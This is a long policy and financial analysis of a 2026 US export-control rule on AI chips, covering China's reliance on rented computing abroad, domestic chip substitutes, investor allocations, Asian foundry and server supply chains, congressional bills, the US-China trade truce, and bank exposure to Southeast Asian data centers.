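2027: 32% × 2/3 ≈ 21%

The calculation assumes that the two-thirds refers to computing power. If it refers to spending, electricity or the number of contracts, the true share could be higher or lower, depending on how fast the chips in Southeast Asia are compared with those Chinese companies rent elsewhere. It also assumes that both estimates cover the same companies and, for 2027, that the region's share of rentals stays the same.

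The data-center license applies worldwide, so the whole 23% is potentially at risk. In Southeast Asia, which accounts for the 15%, the five-country license can also hold up new chips, although it does not cover some countries there, such as Vietnam and the Philippines.

Chinese companies are unlikely to lose all the computing capacity they rent. They can keep capacity that BIS licenses, capacity below the threshold, and capacity that runs recommender systems. If these exceptions cover half of what they rent, they lose 11.5% of China's total computing instead of 23%.

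Even a total loss of rented computing could slow Chinese AI without shrinking it, if computing within China grows enough. If China's total computing in 2026 is set at 100 units, 77 are at home and 23 abroad. This example assumes that the part at home doubles to 154 units in 2027. For rented computing to reach 32% of the total, as the Institute for Progress projected, it would have to grow to about 72 units, for a total of about 226. If Chinese companies then lost everything they rent, they would have 154 units, which is 32% less than without the loss but 54% more than in 2026.

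Individual companies differ widely from the averages. A bank that runs a small model on its own servers loses nothing, while a start-up that trains on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia could lose most of its training capacity. Garcia Herrero, like Shah, expects China to lose mainly training capacity. So the share of China's frontier training that depends on rented chips may be considerably higher than 23%, and the share for ordinary AI services is lower.

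### Chinese chips as a replacement

Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, two of the leading Chinese AI chips, perform about 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, according to Garcia Herrero. A company would therefore need about 2.2 to 4 of them to replace one H100, and roughly 1,700 to 3,000 to replace the 758 H100s that reach the rule's threshold. Garcia Herrero does not specify which measure or workload the comparison uses, and the gap can differ a lot between training and inference.

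Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the rated computing power of the H100, and Chinese companies went abroad partly to rent chips of that generation. If the same ratio applies to replacements, it would take between five and nine of the Chinese chips to replace one B200.

A company can make up for slow chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking. In China the tighter limit is the number of chips. AI chip designers compete for SMIC's production lines with companies that make chips for phones and cars. Because each Chinese chip does less work, the designers need several times as much production capacity to deliver the same computing. The equipment controls that worried Gavekal would worsen the shortage, since SMIC needs foreign tools to expand.

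Tencent and Alibaba are more optimistic. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that the company did not see an impact on its cloud business, because that business mostly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Wu said the chips Alibaba designs through its T-Head division could already support training even very large models, and that the company's progress with domestic computing was ahead of its expectations.

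Tencent and Alibaba both had reason to reassure investors, but both acknowledged possible problems. Lau, speaking for Tencent on the same call as Mitchell, said that training would slow. Wu said it was too early to know how the restrictions would affect Alibaba's Qwen models, and he did not expect T-Head to increase production substantially until 2027 or 2028. Analysts expect most of the damage in the intervening two years.

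Domestic chips may still help with training indirectly. If Tencent moves inference to Chinese chips, it can use more of the Nvidia chips it already owns to train models. In early December, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). But large orders from several internet companies at once could lengthen the wait for chips from SMIC.

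Experts who spoke to the news agency AFP similarly expected the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development, according to *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" the domestic industry. If they are right, the rule could lower the profits of Chinese AI developers for a year or two while raising those of Chinese chip makers for longer.

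### Cheaper models and demand at home

Chinese developers have also found customers without having the most computing power. Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, emphasised this in July, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use models from many companies. In the week to 19 July, the top Chinese models there processed 36.39 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), up from 4.37 trillion in late April. The leading American models processed 7.39 trillion in the same July week, according to IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026).

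Low prices drove this growth, and customers who choose a model because it is cheap may not mind if its successor arrives six months late. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures exaggerate the popularity of Chinese models in the wider market. Serving eight times as many tokens takes more computing for inference, some of which Chinese companies also rent abroad.

American companies and officials are meanwhile trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers have kept their costs down partly by doing this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* and the Reuters story in The Business Times both described the chip rule and the action against distillation as a joint threat. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, limits on distillation may have caused part of the delay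 that analysts now expect from the rule, which would make the rule's own effect harder to measure.

Alibaba can also sell more at home. Jacob Cooke, who runs the Beijing consultancy WPIC Marketing + Technologies, told Chan that much of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue already comes from China and that Chinese businesses still have a lot of "untapped demand". This is a fair reason to expect the rule to hurt Alibaba less than start-ups that rely on foreign data centers and customers, but only if Alibaba can get enough chips in China to meet that demand.

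### The GREED & fear letter

Wood's weekly investor letter, *GREED & fear*, changed Jefferies' recommended allocations to several Asian markets in its issue of about 19 November. The Indian news agency ANI reported the change in a story that ran in the newspaper The Tribune and as Webindia123's *India gains in Jefferies' Asia-Pacific portfolio as Taiwan loses ground* (2026). China Money Network summarized The Tribune's version under a headline linking the change to scrutiny of AI chips going to China.

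Wood raised India by one percentage point to 15% of Jefferies' Asia-Pacific portfolio, which excludes Japan, and cut Taiwan by one point to 23%. India made up 13.3% of the MSCI index for the same markets, which Wood uses as a benchmark, and Taiwan made up 26.4%. Jefferies therefore held 1.7 points more in India than the index did and 3.4 points less in Taiwan. The change was small, since it would add only 0.1 points to the portfolio's return if Indian shares returned 10 percentage points more than Taiwanese shares.

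Wood's stated reason was the AI sell-off. He said markets were behaving as if spending on AI data centers had peaked, although there was no clear evidence that it had. He decided to assume for now that "the market signal is the correct one", and left open whether this was the end of the boom or a correction in the middle of it. India's market offers some shelter if spending falls because, unlike Taiwan's, it does not depend heavily on companies that make AI chips and servers. IANS's *Jefferies raises India allocation again amid global AI sector volatility* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds a concern about the high valuations of technology shares.

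None of these accounts mentions the five-country license or gives the November rule as a reason for the change.

The dates also argue against the rule as the main cause. Wood had begun to move money from Taiwan to India before Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and before BIS released anything, as IANS's *Jefferies raises India allocation, cuts Korea and Taiwan* (2026) shows. That report appeared on 9 November and put the change down to fears that AI spending was close to its peak. The index weights below for the earlier date follow from the gaps it gives:

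| Market | By 9 November: Jefferies | Index | About 19 November: Jefferies | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14% (up 2 points) | 12% | 15% (up 1 point) | 13.3% |
| Taiwan | 24% (down 1 point) | 26.8% | 23% (down 1 point) | 26.4% |
| South Korea | 18% (down 1 point) | 19% | – | – |

Two of the three points Wood added to India in November therefore came before the rule. On 12 November, also before the rule, he again wrote about India as a place for money leaving AI shares, but warned that renewed conflict involving Iran could hurt Indian shares, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferies Strategist Sees India Gaining If AI Investors Rotate* (2026).

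Wood's last increase in his recommended India weight, from 14% to 15%, may not have been a more optimistic bet. India's weight in the index rose between the two letters, so staying at 14% would have cut his overweight from 2 points to 0.7. Raising the recommendation to 15% left the overweight at 1.7 points. (The earlier index weight of 12% may be rounded, which would change these figures slightly.) The cut to Taiwan did make Jefferies more cautious, since its underweight grew from 2.8 points to 3.4.

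The rule could have contributed to that cut. Taiwanese companies make Nvidia's chips and many of the servers that hold them, and some of those servers would have gone to Southeast Asian data centers that now need licenses. But even if the rule explained all of the second change, it would account for only a one-point cut to Taiwan and a one-point increase for India, in a shift already under way for other reasons. Based on what Wood is known to have written, almost none of the shift should be attributed to the rule.

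Judging by his earlier letters, the rule could even help some of the AI shares he worries about. In July he warned that cheap Chinese models could destroy a great deal of capital in the US stock market, because investors would question the returns on American spending. If the rule slows Chinese developers, it weakens that threat.

The November letter relates more closely to the rule where it discusses the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. ASEAN received a record $244 billion in foreign direct investment in 2025, which is money that companies put into factories, data centers and other businesses abroad. That was 15% of the world total and 10% more than in 2024. Jefferies credited part of the region's success to its governments' efforts to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. It cautioned that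 maintaining those relationships could become harder with the renewed scrutiny of Nvidia chips that smugglers may have taken through the region to mainland China.

Jefferies's concern also applies to the five-country license, because the license addresses the same suspicion. But the concern is about investment in factories and data centers over several years, and Wood's portfolio is unlikely to reflect it, because Southeast Asian shares make up only a small part of the indexes that investors follow. The accounts report no change to his recommendations for any of the four countries.

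## S&P Global's forecast for Asian chip supply chains

On 21 November 2026, two days after the rule took effect, S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2026) warned that further American restrictions on AI chips for China could follow within six months. It forecast effects on data-center operators in Malaysia and Singapore, and on companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that export chipmaking equipment and other technology hardware.

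The country-risk brief comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells data and risk analysis to banks, insurers and governments. Credit ratings come from a separate division, S&P Global Ratings, which judges how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A downgrade can raise a company's borrowing costs directly, but the brief can affect them only by persuading lenders.

### What the forecast adds to the rule

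S&P Global sees growing support in both US parties for stricter controls, after allegations that Chinese companies got around the existing ones, according to *US-China AI Chip Battle May Intensify* in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. The newspaper presents everything S&P Global's brief says about chips as a forecast and does not mention the November rule. But BIS had already acted on two of the brief's subjects, diversion and remote access, so part of what S&P Global expected was law by the time the brief came out.

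The table separates the two. The last column gives examples of further steps, which are not part of S&P Global's forecast.

| S&P Global's forecast | Already in force by 19 November | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| More limits on advanced chips for China | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips, with faster ones off limits | A ban in law that the president could not lift alone |
| Closer oversight of diversion through other countries | The five-country license | More countries on the list |
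| Closer oversight of Chinese access to cloud computing abroad | The data-center license | A lower threshold |
| Stricter checks on end users in Malaysia and Singapore | A duty to investigate customers and their owners | Local laws, or tracking of installed chips |
| Tighter limits on exporters in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Licenses for AI servers going to the five countries | Limits on chipmaking equipment |

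Malaysia and Singapore could introduce new checks of their own. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) saw the curbs as a chance for the region to toughen its oversight. Singapore also has a reputation to protect. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government said on 16 November it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

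Even one small new restriction before late May 2027 would fulfil the main forecast. For companies in Asia, which restriction comes matters much more than whether the forecast is met, because each would affect a different part of the supply chain.

### From chip designer to data center

Several companies help make an Nvidia server bound for Malaysia. Nvidia designs the processor in California, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. TSMC or a specialist packager then joins it to high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. A server maker, often Taiwanese, mounts eight processors in a machine with power supplies and cooling and ships it to the data center.

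The November rule mostly affects the last of these steps. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an existing license exception for manufacturing advanced chips, so the new requirements should interrupt few shipments between factories. The company that ships the finished server to Malaysia is normally the first to need a license. Companies earlier in the chain are also at risk if they know their products will go to a data center with a large Chinese customer.

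For a server maker, even a license that BIS eventually grants can be expensive. Suppose it has built 1,000 servers at $400,000 each and must wait three months to ship them. If it pays 6% a year on the money tied up in them, the delay costs:

$400 million × 6% × 3/12 = $6 million

That is 1.5% of the order's value, a serious loss for a server maker that earns only a few percent on each machine. The company can avoid the loss by selling the servers to someone else, but only if that buyer wants the same configuration.

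Some servers shipped to Southeast Asia appear to end up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

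The gap alone does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues rely instead on the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures, which rose steeply in 2026. It is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They value the 2026 trade at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 each, that is about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 processors at eight per server. These figures are rough because no one can tell from an average price what was in any one shipment.

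If the November rule or a later one stopped this trade, Taiwanese server makers might lose less than $11 billion because they could sell to other customers while chips are scarce. Makers whose customers are mostly in the five countries would lose the most.

SemiAnalysis also identifies two gaps in the rule. It believes that the largest source of restricted chips reaching China is re-export from the United States, which the five-country license covers only if the chips pass through one of the five. Chinese companies may also still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country. Both gaps are obvious targets for the further controls that S&P Global expects, and closing either would affect American sellers and landlords more than Asian ones.

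### TSMC, Samsung and their smaller customers

The foundry provisions affect manufacturers through a different group of customers: companies that design advanced chips but have no special status with the US government. Many of these chips have nothing to do with AI, but logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or finer are presumed to be controlled AI processors. That includes many processors for phones, cars and network equipment.

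Until November, a foundry or an approved packager could usually clear such a chip by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit. An H100 has 80 billion, while many phone processors have fewer than 30 billion. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, that the rule closes both routes to designers that are located in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of them. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by becoming approved or authorized.

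BIS wants to prevent a scheme in which a Chinese company sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, which orders chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry and keeps each one below the transistor limit. For example, a design the size of an H100 could be split into three chips of about 27 billion transistors each. The company could then have them combined into one processor somewhere else.

The new provisions also affect honest designers. Suppose a Malaysian company has designed a car chip with five billion transistors and wants TSMC to make it. TSMC could previously have cleared the chip based on its transistor count. Now TSMC must treat the chip as an AI processor unless the designer has approved or authorized status, and AI processors need a license to go to Malaysia. The designer could change foundries, but Samsung must follow the same rules.

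In April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to 31 December 2026, six weeks after the November rule. Applicants may then count as authorized for 180 days. If that period starts at the deadline, it ends on 29 June 2027, and a designer without approval by then would need another way to get its chips made.

TSMC and Samsung probably stand to lose more business from chip designers in China than from those in Southeast Asia, because China's chip-design industry is much larger. A Chinese phone maker that designs its own processor can no longer use the transistor count and is unlikely to win US approval. If it turns to SMIC, it will compete for production lines with the Chinese AI chip designers that are trying to replace Nvidia. The foundry provisions could therefore worsen China's shortage of AI chips even when TSMC turns away a phone chip.

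TSMC can probably fill the freed capacity with other orders. BIS treats foundry capacity as scarce. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that allowed some chip sales to China, requires sellers to show that a sale will not divert foundry capacity from more advanced or similar chips for other customers. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Samsung's foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's, so losing a few customers would matter more to it.

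Korean packagers could lose business too. Of the 24 companies on the US list of approved packagers, six are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. A place on the list was valuable because it let them clear chips for designers without approved status. They can still do so for designers in most countries, but not in China or the five countries. The warning dates from 17 November, before the provisions took effect, so it is a forecast of lost orders, not evidence of them.

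### Equipment makers and China's self-reliance

The November rule does not restrict chipmaking equipment, so any effect on Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese equipment makers would have to come from a later control. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of this equipment in 2024, according to a US House committee finding reported by AI CERTs, a training company's website.

Nanos and colleagues list the MATCH Act among upcoming legislation. The bill would press allied governments to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers have long complained that foreign competitors can sell China machines that they cannot, and a common limit would remove that advantage. Of the three countries S&P Global names, Japan has by far the largest equipment industry, so its companies would lose the most.

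Washington can also tighten export controls by enforcing the existing ones. In February 2026, BIS reached a $252 million settlement with a Californian semiconductor company, according to the issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*. A penalty of that size gives foreign suppliers reason to turn down orders that might violate the controls, even if the law doesn't change.

S&P Global expects American controls to speed up China's drive to build its own AI hardware. It also expects Chinese companies to keep looking for computing power abroad, because domestic chips are less capable and in short supply. Both forecasts can be right because money and orders can move to Chinese suppliers in months, while new factories take years. Alibaba's timetable, which shows no large increase in its chip production before 2027 or 2028, supports both.

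Equipment controls would worsen the shortage of Chinese chips, which would prolong Chinese demand for foreign computing and the incentive to evade the November rule.

### The bills before Congress

New legislation is the most likely way for S&P Global's main forecast to come true. Lawmakers want to attach chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy. Congress has passed this act every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might fail on its own has a good chance of passing as part of it.

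By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 18 November, a Straits Times analysis said further curbs were possible because of the push to include export controls in the bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). They became much more likely on 3 December, when Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

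*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three export-control bills. The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass the final text, and the president had to sign it.

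The ban would have little immediate effect on sales. Blackwell chips such as the B200 are well above the ceiling for case-by-case review, so Nvidia cannot realistically expect a license to sell them to China now. But the current limit is a policy that the administration can change, perhaps in return for a concession from Beijing. A ban written into law would remove that option until the middle of 2028 if it began at the end of 2026.

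The other legislation could matter more for Asian supply chains. The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on rented computing, would make the data-center license harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to abandon by arguing that renting is not an export. The MATCH Act would apply to equipment makers that the November rule does not cover.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

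China could respond to further US controls by restricting materials that the same supply chains need. It dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing materials, including some inside chipmaking machines. It introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October controls would have covered some goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

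The truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea on 30 October 2025 suspended the October controls. In return, Washington dropped a threatened extra tariff of 100% and delayed its "affiliates rule" for a year, according to S&P Global's *Geopolitical Risk Brief* (2025). BIS had issued that rule in September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to any business that listed companies own by at least 50%. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

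The two governments had hoped to complete a broader trade deal that year but did not. In September 2026 they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that they formalized the extension on 9 November. China's part is a continued suspension of export controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (Business Standard, 2026).

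The first sign of how Beijing would treat the November rule was restraint. China's suspension of its limits on critical mineral exports to the United States was due to end on 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension to 27 January. The minerals include gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips and optical components. China passed up an easy chance to retaliate, but it may simply have been keeping to the two-month extension agreed in September, so the decision does not show that it accepts the rule.

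If China retaliates, it may target particular companies or materials. In the August brief, S&P Global observed that China was moving from broad tariffs toward targeted measures on sanctions enforcement and technology dependencies. A renewed limit on rare earths would fit that pattern. It would also hurt companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that build machines and components with these materials.

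### Whether the talks will loosen the controls

Washington has made concessions on export controls before. It suspended the affiliates rule under pressure over rare earths and later allowed H200 sales, and *Export Controls Beyond Security* calls the administration's approach to these controls "transactional". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the November rule, also negotiates with China on trade, so he can weigh a chip license against a tariff or a shipment of minerals in the same talks.

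The administration could make concessions without repealing anything. BIS reviews applications for both new licenses, so it could approve more of them or approve them faster. It could also extend the February deadline for existing rentals or raise the computing threshold after the comment period closes on 19 January, nine days after the truce expires. Any of these steps would help data centers and server makers without an announcement that Congress could easily attack.

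Both governments also have reasons to keep talking. They agreed in September to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026), Bremmer considered the November rule a compromise, meant to tighten weak controls without antagonizing China too much while Trump was in Shenzhen to meet Xi.

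But BIS issued the rule three days before that meeting despite the truce. Jensen Huang's links to Megaspeed had made lax enforcement politically damaging, and a visible concession on chips would revive the criticism. Bremmer expects both Trump and the next president to struggle to balance containing China's AI industry with improving relations. The talks could also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy American soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

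If the truce lapses in January, the affiliates rule could return along with China's rare-earth controls. Foundries and equipment makers would have to check whether customers belong to companies on the Entity List and look for other sources of the materials they buy from China. This would disrupt Asian manufacturers more than a ban on Blackwell sales, which Washington already does not permit.

Congress will most likely tighten the law on direct sales while the administration keeps some freedom over licenses for other countries. S&P Global's main forecast would then prove correct, probably within weeks. Its forecast for Malaysia and Singapore is less certain, because their data centers could face stricter checks and still receive most of their servers if BIS approves the applications.

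## How much data-center capacity and lending is exposed

About 32% of the data-center capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant, according to an estimate that Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, published on 24 November 2026. The estimate's upper bound is 63%. The share is above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand.

These percentages measure exposure, which is the capacity the rule could affect. The actual loss may be smaller, because some Chinese tenants will be able to stay and other companies may rent the space of those who leave.

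### Known and unknown tenants

No public data show who uses the region's data centers. For the 32%, Garcia Herrero counted the capacity with known Chinese owners or tenants. For the 63%, she assumed that every unknown tenant was Chinese as well. For every 100 megawatts of capacity, this gives:

known link to China: 32 MW

unknown tenants: 63 − 32 = 31 MW

known, with no link to China: 100 − 63 = 37 MW

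The gap between the two bounds therefore consists entirely of unknown tenants. If these tenants resembled the known ones, 46% of them would be Chinese (32 ÷ 69), and the China-linked total would be about 46 megawatts. The true figure could be higher, because Chinese developers that rent through small cloud companies are hard to trace, or lower, because American cloud companies also keep many of their leases confidential.

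The two bounds may not use the same base. Garcia Herrero gives the 32% as a share of "live capacity" and the 63% as a share of "total data center capacity". If the total includes sites under construction, one can't subtract one percentage from the other. Suppose the region had 50 megawatts under construction for every 100 in operation. Then the lower bound would be 32 megawatts and the upper bound 94.5, and much of the gap would be space that has no tenant yet. She presents the figures as two versions of one estimate, so a common base seems more likely, but the 63% is less certain than the 32%.

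The national figures imply that the China-linked share of capacity varies widely within the region. If Malaysia and Thailand had half of the four countries' live capacity, and 45% of the capacity in each were China-linked, the share in Singapore and Indonesia would have to average 19% for the overall share to be 32%.

Not all China-linked capacity needs a data-center license. The 32% estimate counts owners as well as tenants, but the license depends on who uses the computing. Space that a Japanese bank rents from a Chinese landlord may therefore count toward the estimate without requiring a license. Capacity is also measured in megawatts, which include electricity for any kind of machine. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, a Straits Times report from Johor, notes that Malaysian sites also host social media and e-commerce services, which often run on ordinary servers.

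The rule's size threshold, on the other hand, spares almost no AI data center, in Garcia Herrero's view.

Some exposed capacity lies outside the four countries. She mentions deals under review in Japan and ByteDance's data centers in Finland. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Californian company PaleBlueDot is planning a site in South Korea for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, and that lenders are asking whether it needs a license. PaleBlueDot's American headquarters would not exempt it.

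### The loans behind the buildings

Companies that use data centers have built 48% of live capacity themselves in the United States, but only 16% in Southeast Asia. The other 84% there is colocation, owned by US private-equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked operators that borrow mainly from banks.

This makes the region more vulnerable to the loss of a large customer. If a hyperscaler loses a customer in its own building, it can use the machines for something else, and its other profits cover the cost in the meantime. A colocation landlord may have little income besides rent, part of which it owes to a bank.

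Southeast Asian data centers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, Garcia Herrero reports. In a syndicated loan, several banks share the lending so that none carries all the risk. Applying her percentages to the $48 billion gives these amounts:

| Lenders | Share of loans | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
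| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
| Others, or not identified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

Bloomberg has a similar total, but two accounts of its story differ on the region covered. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), a Spanish version of the story, puts loans to data-center companies across Asia-Pacific at more than $49 billion since 2023. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same news, gives $49 billion for Southeast Asia.

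The $49 billion figure is more likely to cover Southeast Asia than all of Asia-Pacific. AsiaOne, citing the data company Dealogic, reports that Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 up to 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. That puts 2025 at about $25 billion, so those two years alone come to about $62 billion, well above $49 billion.

The $48 billion is the amount banks agreed to lend. Borrowers could now owe much less, because some will have repaid or refinanced their loans and others have not yet drawn on them. Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to rent out Nvidia computing power, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September and has not used any of it. If the lenders cancel the loan, Zankore would lose its funding, and the banks would lose mainly the expected interest and fees. Natixis, Garcia Herrero's employer, is one of those lenders, so it has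 a financial interest in this market.

### How much of the lending depends on China

Garcia Herrero could trace only $3.6 billion of loans, or 7.5% of the $48 billion, to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked customers. She attributes the small figure to scarce data, and it is best read as a minimum. The 80% cutoff also excludes a data center that leases half its space to a Chinese tenant, even though losing that tenant could leave it unable to repay its loan.

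Garcia Herrero's figure may be much too low. Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company that depends heavily on ByteDance, was in talks in October to more than double an existing loan to about $6.6 billion, according to TMTPost's *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元* (2026). If banks agree to the full increase, Bridge alone will be able to borrow almost twice the amount that Garcia Herrero traced for the whole region.

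If lenders had financed every megawatt equally, her capacity estimates would imply that $15.4 billion (32%) or $30.2 billion (63%) of the $48 billion is exposed. This calculation is crude because new AI data centers cost more than old ones and probably carry more debt, but it suggests that the true exposure is several times $3.6 billion.

ByteDance's own $29.6 billion loan needs separate treatment. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of it, or 64%. Garcia Herrero cites reports that the loan will finance data centers in Southeast Asia, but its stated purpose is general corporate use (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). The loan runs for three years and can be extended to five.

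ByteDance owes the banks as a company, whatever it spends the money on, and it can repay them from advertising and its other businesses. Losing access to a data center in Johor would hardly affect its ability to repay, and might save it rent. A landlord in Johor doesn't have that other income, so adding the $29.6 billion to the $48 billion would mix a very safe loan with much riskier ones.

Singapore's banks appear able to absorb a shock. Data centers account for about 3% to 5% of total lending at DBS, OCBC and UOB, according to the research firm CreditSights, which Tan (2026), in *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*, quotes. If 32% of those loans were China-linked, they would make up between 1% and 1.6% of all lending. Suppose a quarter of them then defaulted and the banks recovered 60% of the money. At the upper figure, the loss would be:

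1.6% × 25% × 40% = 0.16% of all loans

That would reduce a year's profit without endangering the bank. The real figure may be lower still for OCBC. After talking to clients, it found that most of its data-center business serves American hyperscalers, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026).

Other analysts agree that the risk is limited. CreditSights expects the near-term impact to be "contained", citing the banks' conservative approach. Citigroup cut its share-price targets for all three banks in the week of the rule, but in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI信贷隐忧波及银行业* (2026), analysts described the banks' data-center exposure as manageable. *‘Highly selective’* (Low, 2026) reported on 9 November, before the rule, that the banks were favoring financially strong owners and reliable cash flows because of wider worries about AI spending.

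Smaller lenders and private credit funds could do worse, since a single loan may be a large part of what they own.

### What happens when a tenant leaves

A hypothetical data center collects $120 million a year in rent, half of it from a Chinese tenant. It spends $30 million a year on running costs and owes banks $600 million, on which it pays $60 million a year in principal and interest. Investors value it at its yearly income after running costs, divided by the 7.5% return they want. The table shows what happens if the Chinese tenant leaves, and what happens if someone else then rents the space for 20% less.

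| $ million | Full | Half empty | Refilled at lower rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 120 | 60 | 108 |
| Income after running costs | 90 | 30 | 78 |
| Loan payments | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Income ÷ loan payments | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Value of the data center | 1,200 | 400 | 1,040 |
| Loan as a share of value | 50% | 150% | 58% |

Rent falls by half, but income falls by two-thirds because running costs stay the same. (In practice, a half-empty building would save a little on maintenance and staff.) The landlord can then cover only half of its yearly loan payments. Loan agreements usually require income to exceed loan payments by a margin, often 20% or more, so the landlord would break its agreement before it missed a payment.

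The banks could then seize the building and sell it. If it sold for $400 million, they would lose a third of their loan. But that price assumes half the building will stay empty forever, which few buyers would expect. A bank that expects a new tenant within a year or two also has good reason to wait. The banks' losses therefore depend mostly on how quickly the landlord can fill the space.

A tenant that ends its lease early may owe an exit fee, but the fee may not cover all of the operator's costs. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction work and loan interest. Half-finished projects are the most exposed because they have all of these costs and no other tenants.

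Banks can also act while the borrower is still receiving rent. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to Bridge's proposed loan that make Bridge responsible for following US chip rules, and a breach could let the banks declare a default (Dina 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, citing Bloomberg). The rule did not cause these terms, because the banks wrote them before the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed broke, which was before BIS released the rule. The terms are evidence that lenders already saw a danger in chip exports.

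The chips are a separate risk because the landlord often does not own them. A "neocloud", a company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, may lease space in the building and have its own loan. If its Chinese customer leaves, the neocloud loses income first, and the landlord loses rent only if the neocloud stops paying. A lender that takes the chips as security also faces the risk that a new owner in one of the five countries will need a license for them. Nvidia has offered some customers guarantees, including support for the resale value of their chips, which would pass part of this risk to Nvidia.

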